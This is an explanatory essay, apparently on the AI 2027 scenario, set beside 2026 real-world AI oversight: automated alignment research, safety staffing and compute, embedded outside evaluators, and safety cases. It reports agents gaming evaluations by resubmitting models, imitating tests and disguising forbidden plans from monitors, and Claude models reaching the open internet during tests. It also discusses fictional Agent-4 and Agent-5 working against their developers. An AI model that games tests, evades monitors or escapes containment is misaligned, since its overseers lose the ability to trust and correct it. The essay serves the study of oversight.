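Chen and colleagues used a second AI system to check the records of all 1,601 methods for cheating, and confirmed it in 39. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. Some agents made training data that imitated the tests, and others disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. None of the winning methods reported came from cheating. But the agents, as Chen and colleagues point out, weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, whereas Agent-4 would be.

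One of their precautions could also help people supervise honest research. Each agent had to write its short paper before seeing any results and couldn't change it afterwards. A second monitor rejected the method if the paper didn't match the code. People therefore had a readable account of every method, and the agents couldn't invent a reason for a success once they had seen the results.

Agents can't improve a model's score on a failure that nobody has thought to test. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts that Claude models got onto the open internet and into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026. Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release hadn't warned it of such severe misalignment. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that can't be solved within the rules. Automated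 researchers could now work on the problem, but only because it had already occurred and prompted the new tests.

Slow tests are another obstacle. An agent could do 144 half-hour training runs in the time it takes to observe a model at work for three days. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability because capability researchers get their results sooner. They suggest training a model to predict which safety experiments will work, so that researchers can run the most promising ones first.

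This is good evidence that AI can speed up the repair of known, measurable faults. It doesn't show that people can use AI to find out whether Agent-5 is safe, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that it does.

### How much money, staff and computing power oversight gets

By Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures, 17.5% of OpenBrain's staff in the silo work on alignment, security, monitoring or control, compared with 70% on making the models more capable.

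Figures for the real industry are rougher. According to the documentary *The AI Doc*, cited by Tom's Guide, more than 20,000 people work on AGI and fewer than 200 focus specifically on safety. That would be under 1%, though the share depends heavily on who counts as a safety researcher.

Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, or about $550,000 a day. OpenAI spends roughly that much each day searching its old agent records for incidents. That is a lot for a field with so few specialists, but finding out what a large AI workforce has already done can evidently use that much.

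OpenBrain makes a much bigger change to its computing budget. *AI 2027* gives the example of spending 40% of it on alignment training instead of 1%. If that means 40% of all the company's chips, the share left for everything else falls from 99% to 60%. By Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate of how research slows when chips are scarce, OpenBrain would still work at about 82% of its previous pace. If this uncertain estimate is roughly right, a company could put far more computing power into safety and keep most of its speed.

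More chips would help most with work that AI can do reliably, such as running tests or scanning messages, but they wouldn't increase the number of trusted judges. OpenBrain's ten specialists were its scarcest resource in September, and it could have started looking for more of them in January.

### Outsiders inside the companies

In 2026, American AI companies began to let outsiders examine their work from within. Amodei promised in September that Anthropic would take in "embedded evaluators", independent researchers with the same kind of access as employees, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. At the end of the month, executives of six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the accord included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess safety practices.

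The companies and evaluators then had to agree on who would control the findings. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, people familiar with the talks said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

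Ten days later, Anthropic announced better terms for evaluators. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction. Newer evaluators get less favorable terms. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval to publish.

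METR's access doesn't cover model architecture, which determines whether a model can pass reasoning to itself as vectors. METR could still test how readable the written reasoning is, but it might not learn that a new design was about to make the reasoning unreadable.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, which it says fulfill its commitments under the White House accord. Each group gets the access its assessment requires, which can include source code, training data and unreleased models. Goodfire, for example, will study the models' internal workings and help monitor training. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz approves of the choice of groups but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

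A six-person team from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI and publish two reports. The team can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can reveal the refusal.

Apollo's work also depends on staff being willing to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, that fear could keep evaluators from getting the information they most need.

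Independence is a problem at Anthropic too. The first embedded evaluator it named was Faculty, which Accenture owns. Anthropic will pay for this work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they examine.

Six people also have far too much to read. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once on one platform, or 5,000 for each METR employee. But evaluators can do useful work without reading everything, such as planting faults to see whether the company's monitors catch them. METR's November report on the pace of Anthropic's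 research also shows how much a small team can learn about a company's speed.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make evaluation results informative beyond the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said evaluations become less accurate as systems grow more complex, especially when several agents work together. That problem would be most extreme with Agent-4's collective.

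### Making companies argue that a model is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the idea to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI companies should be able to make such an argument before developing a model, as well as before deploying it. Making the argument before development matters at OpenBrain because Agent-4 does its damage without ever reaching customers.

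OpenAI describes its outside assessments, which cover models in training and internal use, as complementing its own safety cases. Apollo will examine four claims:

- Training didn't reward the model for working against its developers.
- Demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour.
- The model hasn't attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

In September, OpenBrain's leaders could insist that nobody had proved Agent-4 was misaligned, but they could not have made a good case that it was safe, given its training, its neuralese and the probe results. A rule requiring a convincing safety case before each stage of training or internal use would therefore have stopped them without anyone having to prove misalignment.

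A safety case can also be correct but miss the danger. In the race ending, a safety case shows that Agent-5 would always refuse malicious requests from bad actors, which is true according to a footnote. OpenBrain releases the model to the public based on this safety case, even though Agent-5 is already working against everyone.

| Measure | What it helps people do | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
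| Embedded evaluators | Learn how fast research is going and whether safeguards work | Reading most of the output |
| Safety cases | Judge a model claim by claim before using it | Catching mistakes that authors and reviewers share |
| Outside auditors under the accord | Check a company's safety practices | Enforcing any changes |

None of these measures lets outsiders stop a training run, but the right to publish could still help people decide in time. At OpenBrain, an evaluator with METR's terms could have published its own findings about Agent-4 without waiting for someone to leak the memo.
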